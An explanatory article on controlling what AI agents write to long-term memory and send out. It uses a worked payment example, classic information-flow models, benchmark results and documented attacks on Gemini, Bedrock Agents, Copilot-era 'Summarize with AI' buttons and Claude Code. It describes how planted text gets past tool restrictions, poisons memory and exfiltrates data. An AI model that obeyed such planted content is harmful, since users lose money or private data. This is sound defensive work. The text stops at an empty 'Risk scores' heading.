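# Controlling what an AI agent stores from its tools and what it sends out from memory

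## How agent memory works, and the two data flows that need control

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model acts through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or make a payment. Many agents also keep a long-term memory that carries information from one session to the next, so users don't have to repeat themselves. But an agent with memory can also store an unchecked claim from an email and act on it weeks later as fact, or recall a private detail and send it to someone who should not see it.

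*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, its memory, its tools, and the outside environment that the tools read and change. It ranks memory from none, to notes that last for one session, to a store that persists across sessions. Both problems become much worse when memory persists across sessions.

### The agent loop

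Suppose a user, Mara, has an assistant that reads her email, keeps notes between sessions, sends email and calls a payments API (an interface through which one program sends instructions to another). When she asks it for something, the program running the assistant starts a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The program sends the model a conversation history containing the developer's standing instructions and Mara's request. The model returns either an answer for Mara, which ends the loop, or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the tool result (the email, web page, file or API response that comes back) to the history, and sends the whole history to the model again.

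Every message in the history has a role, such as "user" or "tool", but the program turns the history into one string of text before the model reads it. Mara's request and the body of a stranger's email therefore reach the model through the same channel. The model can only propose a tool call, which has no effect until the program executes it, so the program can refuse. A check that ordinary code runs before execution is called an *action gate*.

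The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. It holds the conversation history, the descriptions of the available tools, and whatever the program has loaded from memory. A new session starts with a fresh history, and earlier conversations don't change the model, so anything the agent needs to keep between sessions must be stored outside the model.

### Writing, storing and recalling

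Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe such a store with three operators. Let $\mathcal{M}_t$ be its contents at step $t$, and $\phi_t$ the material that the agent has just produced or received, in which they explicitly include tool outputs. Then

$$\mathcal{M}^{\text{form}}_{t+1}=F(\mathcal{M}_t,\phi_t),\qquad \mathcal{M}_{t+1}=E(\mathcal{M}^{\text{form}}_{t+1}),\qquad m_t=R(\mathcal{M}_t,o_t,\mathcal{Q}).$$

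Formation, $F$, picks out what might be useful later and turns it into candidate entries. Evolution, $E$, fits these into the existing store and may merge duplicates, settle conflicts or drop entries of little use. Retrieval, $R$, builds a query from the agent's current observation ($o_t$) and the task ($\mathcal{Q}$), and returns the relevant content, $m_t$. The model then chooses its next action from $o_t$, $m_t$ and $\mathcal{Q}$. An entry in the store is a *memory item*, and loading items into the context for a new task is *recall*.

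In this scheme, formation selects content for its future usefulness, regardless of its truth or source, although $E$ may detect that two entries disagree. Formation also extracts and condenses, so a memory item is often a sentence the model composed rather than a copy of what it read. *Promotion* occurs when content from a tool result becomes an item that later sessions treat as reliable, and it goes unnoticed if nobody reviews it. A *write gate* is a check between the decision to remember something and its storage. Content reaches the store through several write channels, and some systems update the store continuously while others wait until a task ends.

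Kim and colleagues note that agents commonly search their memory by similarity of meaning, whereas traditional software uses predefined queries. A request about Tuesday can therefore bring back anything in the store that concerns Tuesdays. Similarity search does not determine whether an item is suitable for the recipient of the agent's next email.

Researchers sort the contents of memory by function, but they do not fully agree on the categories. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) defines *factual memory* as holding user profiles, past dialogue and facts about the world, such as the bank account number of Norden, a supplier that Mara pays. *Experience memory* ("experiential" in the literature) holds records of past attempts and the lessons drawn from them, such as a note that Norden's invoices usually arrive without an order number. *Procedural memory* holds reusable patterns of action, such as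 matching an invoice to its order and then paying it. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps procedures as a separate component, while *Beyond Dialogue Time* puts skills under experience and adds working memory, the scratch space for the current task. The categories also overlap in practice, since the agent in *From Memory to Skills* (2026) derives procedures and deployable skills from its stored memory.

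The kind of memory matters for security because a wrong fact typically makes one argument of a tool call wrong, while a wrong procedure can change which calls the agent makes in every task that follows it.

### Prompt injection, and why a stored item outlives it

Prompt injection means placing adversarial instructions in a model's input to make the model depart from its task. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace it to the shared channel described above, in which instructions and data are both text. The injection is direct when it is in the prompt submitted to the model, and indirect when it is in an email, page or file that the agent reads later. They add that an attacker may not need an instruction. If the agent carries out exactly the steps the user wanted but takes the account number from a forged invoice, the money still goes to the wrong account, and a filter that looks for suspicious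 commands would find none.

An injection in an email can affect the model only while the email is in the context, so the danger ends with the session unless something from the email was stored in memory. A stored item returns whenever recall selects it, even in sessions where nobody opens the email, and deleting the email doesn't delete the item. The item may also seem more trustworthy than the email did, because a summary in the assistant's own words no longer resembles a message from a stranger. This change is called *laundering*.

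Girrens and Wang illustrate the delay with an agent that saves the details of an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. A stored instruction can distort Tuesday's plan, which they call a delayed planning attack. In a delayed execution attack, the plan can stay intact while a stored account number corrupts the payment. Kim and colleagues list memory poisoning under the strongest kind of attacker, one with access to the agent's internal components, and they consider that kind less practical. Their assessment fits an attacker who edits the store directly, but it understates the risk for an assistant like Mara's, where the attacker only has to supply a document, such as the Monday invoice, that the agent will fetch and save.

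### Mara's three cases

In case A, the assistant reads an email saying that the supplier Norden has a new bank account, and stores this. Weeks later, Mara asks it to pay Norden's invoice for 4,800 euros, and it recalls the new account and prepares the payment. The email may be a fraud, or a Norden bookkeeper may have mistyped a digit. The email may also be correct and the assistant may have misread it; Costa and colleagues point out that models make mistakes even when all their data is trustworthy. The loss is the same in all three cases, and a defence that only looks for attackers would miss the two caused by honest mistakes.

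In case B, Mara once mentioned that she has hospital treatment on Tuesdays. Now she asks the assistant to move a client's Tuesday meeting. The assistant recalls the treatment, which is relevant, and gives it as the reason in its message to the client. No attacker is involved, and every fact in the message is true.

Case C combines the two. An outsider's email leads the assistant to store a note about where certain information should go. In a later session, the assistant recalls the note, mistakes it for one of Mara's own arrangements, and sends private data to the outsider.

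### Two old problems

Computer security researchers were working on both flows half a century ago. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by Kenneth Biba for the US Air Force, called protection "two-pronged", covering both the proper dissemination of information and its validity. Case B is a failure of dissemination, or *confidentiality*. Case A is a failure of *integrity*, because content gained authority without being verified.

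Biba's example for keeping the two separate was a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, and the military depends on it being correct in a national emergency. A single security level can't specify both that anyone may read the data and that almost nobody may change it. Norden's account number also needs separate levels, because it is hardly a secret but an error in it costs 4,800 euros.

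His report proposes several integrity rules, of which the low-water mark policy comes closest to what an agent needs. Each active program $s$ and each piece of stored data $o$ has an integrity level $il$. When the program reads the data, its own level becomes

$$il'(s)=\min\{il(s),\,il(o)\},$$

and from then on it may modify only data at or below that level. Biba proves that along any chain of reads and writes, however long, the last object never has a higher integrity level than the first. In Mara's terms, an assistant that has read an unverified email could not write a trusted memory item afterwards, whatever words it chose.

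Biba conceded that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lock itself out of data it needs by reading the wrong thing, and the only recovery is to restart it. For an agent, a restart means a new session with an empty context, but this doesn't help if memory brings back yesterday's email without its level. Biba also considered a variant in which the level of the modified data drops as well, and judged it ill-suited to a computer system because it makes improper changes apparent without preventing them. Labels on memory items have the same limitation unless a gate checks them.

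*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) is the starting point for confidentiality. It defines "security" and "compromise" precisely in a model of a computer system. Lecture notes from Purdue University state the two rules the model is known for. A program may not read data above its level ("no read up") or, unless it has special trust, write to a level below its own ("no write down"), so secrets can move only upwards.

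In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, generalised this beyond ranked levels. Her model has a set of security classes, a relation $\rightarrow$ that says which class may flow into which, and an operator $\oplus$ that gives the class of any combination. A value computed from $a_1,\dots,a_n$ may flow into $b$ only if

$$\underline{a_1}\oplus\dots\oplus\underline{a_n}\rightarrow\underline{b},$$

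where the underlined letters stand for the classes. In her example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a combination of medical and financial data may go only to places cleared for both. The model separates the right to access information from the right to pass it on, and case B turns on exactly that distinction. Mara's assistant may know about the hospital. The client may not.

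### How labels combine

*Information-flow control* means attaching labels to data, combining the labels whenever data is combined, and enforcing rules on where the result may go. A *sensitivity label* answers the question "who may observe this data?" and an *origin label* answers "what sources influenced this data?", as *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases them. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agent designers have recently begun to use such labels to enforce deterministic policies on tool calls. The labels are separate from the text, so the program can compare them without relying on the model's judgment.

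Two trust levels and a set of permitted readers are enough to show the arithmetic. With trusted ranked above untrusted, data with trust $t_1$ and readers $R_1$ combines with data of trust $t_2$ and readers $R_2$ as

$$(t_1,R_1)\sqcup(t_2,R_2)=(\min(t_1,t_2),\;R_1\cap R_2).$$

The lowest trust wins, and the reader sets intersect. In the illustration that Costa and colleagues give, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text made from both. An origin label can also name the possible writers instead of giving a level, and then the sets grow: all four people might have contributed to the combined text. Applied to Mara's cases, with readers chosen for the example:

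| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| A: Mara's request to pay Norden | trusted | Mara, Norden, payments provider |
| A: stored note of the new account | untrusted | Mara, Norden, payments provider |
| A: payment call built from both | **untrusted** | Mara, Norden, payments provider |
| B: Mara's request to move the meeting | trusted | Mara, client |
| B: Mara's remark about her treatment | trusted | Mara |
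| B: email to the client built from both | trusted | **Mara** |

Costa and colleagues describe two policies that a program can check against such labels before it runs a tool. The integrity policy allows a consequential call only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows an *outbound call* (one that carries data to somebody other than the user) only if every recipient is among the permitted readers. The integrity policy stops the payment in case A, which the confidentiality policy would let through. Only the confidentiality policy stops case B, because all the data there came from Mara herself. Either policy stops case C, which involves both an untrusted note and data that only Mara may read.

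The integrity policy alone does not seem to be enough. Costa and colleagues observe that under this policy any improper release would happen in a trusted context, so one can assume it was intentional. Case B seems to be a counterexample, because the context is entirely trusted but Mara did not intend the release.

Labels have two limits. First, an origin label records influence, not evidential support. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false memory item can cause an action "while supporting nothing". Norden's account number could be wrong even if its origin were recorded perfectly. Second, labels on data don't cover everything an observer can infer. Denning distinguished explicit flows, in which data moves, from implicit flows, in which a decision reveals it. The guarantee proved by Costa and colleagues covers only explicit flows. For example,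 if the assistant never mentions the hospital but declines every Tuesday for six months, the client may still infer the reason.

The most common practical problem is *label creep*, in which combined labels tend to become so restrictive that they block useful actions. Language models make it worse because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped a given output, so the cautious choice is to give the output the combined label of everything the model read. One unverified email in the context then makes every proposed tool call untrusted.

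Systems therefore need authorised exceptions. *Endorsement* means deliberately raising an item's trust, with authorisation, as when Mara rings Norden on a number she already had and confirms the new account. *Declassification* means deliberately releasing sensitive data to a wider audience, with authorisation. *A Model for Delimited Information Release* (Sabelfeld and Myers) gives password checking as an everyday example, because a login page has to reveal a little about the password whenever it rejects a wrong guess. Mara might likewise tell the client that she is unavailable on Tuesdays without saying why.

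## Finding every path from a tool result into memory

A write gate controls only the writes that pass through it, so the developer of an assistant like Mara's needs a list of every way content can reach the store. A list that starts from the assistant's "save to memory" tool will probably miss some of them. It is safer to start from what the program will load into context in the next session, which may include a database of facts, summaries of earlier sessions, a notes file, saved skills and some configuration files. The developer then looks for every piece of code that can change any of these. For each one, the developer records what triggers the write, who or what decides the wording, which sources can be in the context at that moment, and what checks the content before storage.

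*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did much of this work for current agents. It identifies four write channels, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines the stored content. The channels aren't defined by the kind of input, so the email about Norden's new bank account could get into memory through any of them.

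### The four write channels

**Explicit instruction.** The email contains an instruction to remember the new account. This instruction both triggers the write and supplies its content, because the agent stores what the text tells it to store without further reasoning. The memory feature would be working as intended if Mara had typed the same sentence, but the agent doesn't check whether the instruction came from her.

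**Standing policy.** The system prompt, which holds the developer's permanent instructions to the model, may tell the agent to save whatever is relevant or important. Dash and colleagues cite OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as using such criteria. The model can judge any incoming content against them and save it without being asked. A regular supplier's bank details would qualify on almost any reading of "important". Such a policy puts no enforceable limit on what the agent may store, or from which sources.

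In **compaction**, an agent condenses its history into a shorter record and keeps it. Many agents do this when the context window fills up or a session ends. A threshold in the system triggers compaction, and the content of the record depends on the compaction prompt and how the model summarises. Mara's own remarks and a stranger's email go into the same summary. Compaction prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so the summary can make the new account number appear to come from a trusted source without any special effort from an attacker.

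**Experience turned into a procedure.** Some agents convert a finished task into a reusable skill. A new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or simple success can trigger this, and the agent itself judges whether the steps are worth keeping. If Mara's assistant has just paid Norden at the new account, a skill for paying Norden may include that account as one of its steps. No inspection takes place before the agent saves the skill file. (If Mara had asked for the skill, the write would count as an explicit instruction, because her request would be the trigger.)

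### Nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues trace the openness of these channels to nine vulnerabilities, which they sort by where the fault lies.

| Level | Vulnerability | Channels it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't reliably separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
| Model | It can't reliably tell which source a statement came from | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | The policy on what to remember is vague | Standing policy |
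| Prompt | The compaction prompt doesn't filter by source | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing validates content between the decision to write and storage | All except skills |
| Architecture | User messages, tool results and old memories share one context | All except skills |
| Architecture | Outside content can influence when compaction happens | Compaction |
| Architecture | Nothing inspects a new skill before storage | Skills |
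| Architecture | Repeated use reinforces a bad skill | Skills |

The grouping helps developers decide what to repair. A developer who builds on somebody else's model can do little about the faults in the first two rows. The two prompt faults are easy to improve, but even a better-worded policy still depends on how the model interprets it. The other five faults are in ordinary software, so the developer can add a write gate or record sources without waiting for a better model.

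Dash and colleagues describe the path in the last row only for Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that revises its own skills. Hermes treats every step that ran without an error as validated and builds later revisions around it. But a payment to the wrong account also runs without an error, so an assistant with such a loop could pay a fraudster three times and treat the procedure as better established each time.

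### How often hostile content gets in

MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark, contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case has two sessions. In the first, a user gives the agent an ordinary task whose material contains the attacker's content. When the session ends, a language model judge checks the agent's memory for an item that carries the attacker's intended meaning, even if the wording differs. In the second session, the user asks something related, and the judge decides whether the agent's response or action reflects the planted item. The judge's decisions matched a manual check of a random sample.

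The test's attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's content reached the store, whether or not it later affected the agent. Its retrieval success rate is the share of those successful writes that influenced the agent in the later session. To count, the agent must act or answer according to the stored content, not just recall it.

OpenClaw and Hermes both ran with their default prompts and memory settings on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34.25% of cases, and 17.40% of those writes influenced it later. For Hermes, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. These are unweighted averages over the attack classes. OpenClaw's averages cover one class fewer because it doesn't turn experience into skills. Without that class, Hermes's averages would be about 68% and 65%.

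The results behind these averages vary widely. In the table below, "both" is the product of the two rates, which estimates how often a single attempt changes behaviour.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Later influence | Both | Hermes: stored | Later influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
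| Repetition ahead of compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | **0.5%** | 64.50% | 42.12% | **27.2%** |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Bad step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

The class closest to case A is the plausible false fact, a false statement in a document that reads like routine business information and comes with no instruction to remember it. On OpenClaw, 8.33% of these statements reached memory and 5.93% of those had a later effect, or about one attempt in 200. On Hermes, 64.50% reached memory and 42.12% of those had a later effect, or more than one attempt in four. The 5.93% figure for OpenClaw is based on little data, because the benchmark has 600 cases of this class and a write rate of 8.33% would leave only about fifty stored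 items to follow up.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. First, Hermes has a much more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to keep, and it compacts its memory at a threshold of 2,200 characters, roughly a page of text, so inferred writes happen often. Second, Hermes puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw recalls an item only if the agent decides to call a search tool. For plausible false facts, the two choices seem to matter about equally, since Hermes stored them nearly eight times as often as OpenClaw and, once they were stored, followed them about seven times as often.

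The study didn't vary one setting at a time, so other differences between the agents may explain part of this. One row is close to a controlled comparison. Commands that wait for the user's reply entered both stores at similar rates, 68% and 76%, but they influenced OpenClaw in 14% of the follow-up sessions and Hermes in 93%. We would expect this gap if automatic loading causes much of the harm. It can't be the only cause, though, because Hermes also loaded the plausible false facts automatically, and more than half of them had no effect.

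The benchmark is better for comparing designs than for predicting how often a real assistant would go wrong. Each follow-up question was about the subject of the planted item, which might not come up for months in ordinary use. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test placed the hostile material beside the user's request and labelled it as untrusted external data, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that a different model might also give different rates. In July 2026, *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* examined stealthy memory injection in persistent personal agents. Its scoring also covers a fresh session, and only agents that state, use or act on the planted fact as if it were true receive the highest scores.

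A developer can use the two-session method to test the inventory. They put a harmless invented fact into an email, a web page and a file, give the assistant ordinary work with each, end the session, and search everything the next session will load. If the fact turns up somewhere the inventory doesn't list, the inventory is incomplete.

### Four cases in real products

Researchers have documented silent or misleading writes to memory in several commercial products. Three of the cases below are demonstrations. Marketing departments were already using the other, which Microsoft reported.

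Google's Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted data. Security researcher Johann Rehberger got around this restriction in early 2025, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. He uploaded a document and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini add a condition to the summary that a common reply, such as "yes", would trigger a memory write. When he gave that reply, Gemini treated the write as the user's request and saved false details about him.

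MPBench found that this class of attack got into OpenClaw's memory 68% of the time, compared with 18% for a direct command. A rule that blocks memory writes only while the agent is reading a document fails because the document's text stays in the conversation afterwards. Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once untrusted data has entered the context.

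Gemini showed a notice when it saved something, with a link to the stored items, so an attentive user could have caught the change. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Rehberger had reported the memory problem in December 2024 and the underlying technique more than a year before that, and he mentions no fix in his account. According to Techzine, Google had restricted how Gemini renders links to stop an earlier form of data theft, but had not fixed the underlying delayed-call problem.

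**Amazon Bedrock Agents.** In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that an attacker could write to an agent's memory through compaction. The team tested a travel assistant, built on Amazon's service for hosting agents, that could book trips and read websites. At the end of a session, the service has a model summarise the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and it can keep the summary for up to 365 days. The summarised history includes tool results. When a user gave the assistant the address of a malicious page, the page's text caused the model to record the attacker's instructions as though they were one of the session's topics.

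The user saw nothing unusual, because the text was aimed at the later summary and did not affect the answer in progress. Days later, the service loaded the summary into the agent's system instructions. The agent booked a new trip correctly but also used its web-reading tool to send the booking details to an outside address, completing every step of case C.

Amazon's default summary prompt made matters worse because it included an instruction never to forget any detail. Unit 42 had left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional content filter, switched off, and does not consider the result a vulnerability in the platform. Amazon replied that turning on Guardrails with its prompt-attack policy gives effective protection. Unit 42 agrees that this filter and an optional screening prompt can mitigate this specific attack. Unit 42 gives no success rate, so the case shows that the path exists but gives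 little evidence of how reliably it works.

**Recommendation poisoning.** Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, including one security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons were available as a marketing aid.

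These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft didn't measure how many produced a memory item, and notes that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

The text arrived as a message from the user, not as a tool result. Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who can inject text through the user's channel, so their benchmark doesn't test this path. If the origin label records everything in the user's message box as Mara's own words, the company's advertisement will get the highest level of trust. The list of write paths therefore needs an entry for prompts that someone else composed, with a different label from the text she typed.

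**Claude Code.** In the fourth case, the attack bypasses the agent's decisions about what to remember. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes in files called MEMORY.md. In the version Cisco examined, the program loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt. Cisco's researchers prepared a software project that needed an extra package. Claude Code offered to install it, the user approved, and an installation script overwrote the memory files of every project. The script also changed a configuration file whose output entered the context before every prompt, and altered the user's settings so that switching off automatic memory had no effect.

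In the demonstration, the compromised agent then advised storing a secret key in the project's source code and gave no warning. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, which one of the researchers wrote for the software-security organisation OWASP, calls the finding MemoryTrap.

None of the four channels describes this write. The model never chose to store anything, and a check inside the memory tool would not have detected the change, because the script wrote directly to the disk. Any tool that can run commands or edit files can write to memory if the store consists of files it can reach.

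In an interview in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler calls the method remediated. That is true of the path with the highest authority, because version 2.1.50 of Claude Code stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. Cisco doesn't suggest that the files became harder to overwrite. Anthropic says that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine, that scripts running under the account may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Desktop software commonly draws the trust boundary there, but a developer who does so has to assume that memory files may contain content from anyone whose code the user has run.

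### Errors that nobody planted

Memory items can also be wrong without any attacker, and the measured error rates are high enough to matter. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested each operation of a memory system separately, whereas earlier benchmarks had mostly looked at final answers. They generated long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users, marked what a system should remember after each session, and had GPT-4o compare this with what the system did remember.

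On the shorter of the two datasets, the accuracy of extracted items ranged from 32% to 62% across the five systems where it could be measured. Accuracy was between 86% and 92% among items that matched something the system was supposed to remember, so most of the errors were in the extra material that the systems saved. An agent with a vague standing policy is prone to save that kind of material.

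Chen and colleagues also planted distractors, false statements that the assistant made in passing and the user never confirmed. The systems ignored between 45% and 81% of them. Memobase ignored the most, but it had captured only 15% of what it should have remembered, so a high score on this measure can simply mean that a system stores very little. MemOS captured the most (74%) and ignored the fewest distractors.

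The systems did worse at updating. Five of the six missed between 52% and 94% of the changes they should have recorded, and the sixth missed 37%. Chen and colleagues attribute these omissions mainly to facts that the system had never stored. That makes some of them less dangerous than they sound, because a missing account number can't misdirect a payment the way an old one can if it stays in memory after Norden's correction.

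These figures describe systems from 2025, and newer extractors may do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports 95.66% extraction accuracy on the same dataset for one of its models and 94.55% correct updates for another, but these are its developers' own results. Both papers test memory of conversations, and how accurately agents store what they read in emails, files and web pages is less well measured.

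Better extraction would not prevent every honest error either. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) examined what happens to remarks that were tentative or once true. In one experiment, someone mentions early in a conversation that a colleague has administrator rights. The rights later lapse, but nobody says so in that conversation. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, stored a confident statement that she was an administrator. An agent deciding on access requests then wrongly granted 69% of them with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation did include the correction, both products updated the item and the agent made no wrong grants.

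The experiment was small, with 16 requests for each product and condition, and Kwon designed the scenarios so that the decision depended only on the stored item. It therefore isolates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice. It still seems likely to be common, because people often correct information in ways the assistant has no access to. If Norden's bookkeeper phones Mara to say that the account number in last week's email had a wrong digit, and Mara writes the correct number on paper, the assistant still has the wrong one.

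## Deciding what may be stored

Once a developer knows every path into memory, they can route all of them through one write gate. The gate can keep the claim that Norden changed banks attached to its source, and it can prevent later sessions from paying money based on an email that nobody checked. It can't establish whether the claim is true.

### The write gate step by step

When the email arrives, the program first copies it unchanged into an evidence log, with an identifier, the time and the name of the tool that fetched it. The log entry proves only that Mara received this text. Ordinary recall must not search the log, because it could then return text that was never approved for memory.

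The model then extracts a candidate item, which should contain a single claim and its source. For example, it should store "An email that Mara received on 3 March gave X as Norden's new account number" rather than "Norden's account number is X". The version with the source stays true even if the email is a fraud, and the model can see in a later session that the claim needs checking.

Next, ordinary code copies the source and time from the log entry. The model should not supply them, because it may confuse one source with another. The code also sets a scope, which limits the tasks that may use the item, and an expiry date, after which recall skips the item.

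Finally, the gate applies its rules and stores, quarantines or rejects the candidate. A quarantined item stays on disk, but recall can't load it until someone authorized endorses it. The gate discards a rejected candidate but keeps the log entry, so Mara can still find the email if the gate was wrong.

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan, August 2026), a post for the security company Forcepoint, includes a sample record with fields for the content, the source and its type, the component that created the item, the time, the user's confirmation, and trust and risk scores. The record below leaves out the scores and adds fields that later controls need.

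| Field | Value in case A | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An email gave X as Norden's new account number | Keeps the claim tied to its source |
| Source | External email, with the sender's address | Supplies the origin label |
| Evidence | Identifier of the logged email | Leads back to the original wording |
| Write channel | Standing policy | Shows why the agent saved it |
| Time and expiry | 3 March; lapses after 30 days if unconfirmed | Stops old claims from lingering |
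| Scope | Norden's invoices | Keeps it out of unrelated tasks |
| Permitted readers | Mara, Norden, payments provider | Supplies the sensitivity label |
| Conflicts with | The account on earlier invoices | Warns that one of the two is wrong |
| Confirmed by | Nobody | Records any endorsement |
| Status | Quarantined | Tells recall whether it may load the item |

### Rules for five kinds of claim

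Most items need only a good record, but claims about permissions, payments, contacts, standing instructions and existing items should also have fixed rules in code, because errors in them can redirect money or private data.

An agent should never grant anything on the basis of a stored claim of permission. The agents in Kwon's experiment gave access to a former administrator because their memory still described her as an administrator. An agent that checks current rights in the access system before each decision avoids this error and has little reason to store the claim.

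New payment details should stay in quarantine until someone confirms them through a contact route that was on file before the details arrived, not through a phone number in the email that supplied them.

Contact details need similar care. In one example from *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026), an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the user's message to the new address. In another, an email politely introduces an outsider as a new team member who should receive copies of contracts. A reasonable rule lets an email add a person to the address book but not replace a known address or add a recipient to future messages.

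The gate should accept standing instructions only from the developer or from text that Mara typed herself, which excludes prompts prefilled by a website's button. If somebody emails to ask for copies of all future invoices, the gate can store the fact that they asked, but it shouldn't store the request as an instruction.

When a candidate contradicts an existing item, the gate should keep both and mark both as disputed. If it held back only the candidate, the old account number would stay in use, and Mara might pay 4,800 euros into an account that Norden has closed.

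### Case A at the gate

The Norden email falls under two of these rules because it contains payment details and contradicts an existing item. The gate quarantines the new account number and flags the old one as disputed. When Mara asks for the invoice to be paid, the assistant has to tell her that it has no undisputed account to use. She rings Norden on the phone number she already had.

The call will expose a fraudulent email. It will also catch a bookkeeper's mistyped digit, provided that Mara compares the whole number and doesn't just ask whether the account has changed. Catching a misreading by the assistant doesn't require a call, because code can check that the number in the candidate appears character for character in the logged email. If Norden really has changed banks, Mara loses only a few minutes by calling.

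This procedure treats every change of account as suspect. Developers would prefer a gate that holds back only false changes, and most of the proposals below attempt some version of that.

### Narrow write policies

According to Dash and colleagues, the simplest first line of defence is a precise policy on what the agent may store, and they cite OpenClaw's lower write rates as evidence. Code should enforce as much of the policy as possible, so that less depends on how the model interprets the system prompt. For example, the gate might accept preferences only from Mara's typed messages and reject skills whose steps contain an account number.

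A policy that lets an agent store only permitted kinds of information can be applied without judging whether a particular item is false. Its drawback is predictable, because the agent forgets everything outside those kinds, whether or not it is true.

### Content detectors

A detector reads incoming text and flags what looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors that other researchers had built against prompt injection. The table separates attacks with visible cues (immediate or delayed commands to remember something, and repetition before compaction) from attacks that read like ordinary content (plausible false facts, invented records of success, and bad steps in a skill).

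| Detector | Model size (parameters) | All attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | Caught: visible cues | Caught: ordinary-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 86 million | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| CommandSans | 279 million | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| DataFilter | 8 billion | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| PromptArmor | 70 billion | **67.67%** | **1.00%** | **84.44%** | **42.50%** |

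PromptArmor, which prompts a general-purpose model to look for injections, did best by a wide margin. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as attacks, so on this test the items it flagged were less likely to be attacks than the items it didn't. Every detector did much worse on attacks that read like ordinary content. The overall rates also depend on the mix of attacks, and an attacker who knows about the detector can choose the kind it misses.

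Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of ordinary-looking attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%, but it also raised false alarms from 0.33% to 5.33% and slightly reduced detection of obvious attacks. An adapted PromptArmor caught 61.60% of attacks overall, with a false alarm rate of 2.67%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a plausible false policy has nothing in its wording to detect.

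Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap with their own attack emails. PromptArmor, this time using ChatGPT, detected 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

Running the detector on the extracted item instead of the email does not solve the problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a laundered item looks the same as a benign summary unless a record shows where it came from.

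Even the best result looks weaker once one allows for how rare attacks are. Suppose that Mara's assistant considers 1,000 incoming items, of which 5 are poisoned. At PromptArmor's rates,

$$5\times 0.6767\approx 3.4\ \text{caught},\qquad 5-3.4=1.6\ \text{missed},\qquad 995\times 0.01\approx 10\ \text{good items flagged}.$$

Among 1,000 items, five of them poisoned, the detector catches about 3, misses 2 and flags 10 good ones, so about a quarter of its warnings are correct. If all five attacks looked like ordinary content, it would catch about 2 and miss 3. If only one item in 1,000 were poisoned, about one warning in sixteen would be correct. With five poisoned items, CommandSans would flag about 448 good items and catch fewer than 3 poisoned ones.

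The detector still reduces the poisoned share of items that get through from 0.5% to about 0.16%, so it is worth having if it takes few resources to run. But a gate that rejected everything PromptArmor flagged would discard about three good items for each bad one. The gate should therefore quarantine flagged items until somebody reviews them or lets them expire.

### Risk scores

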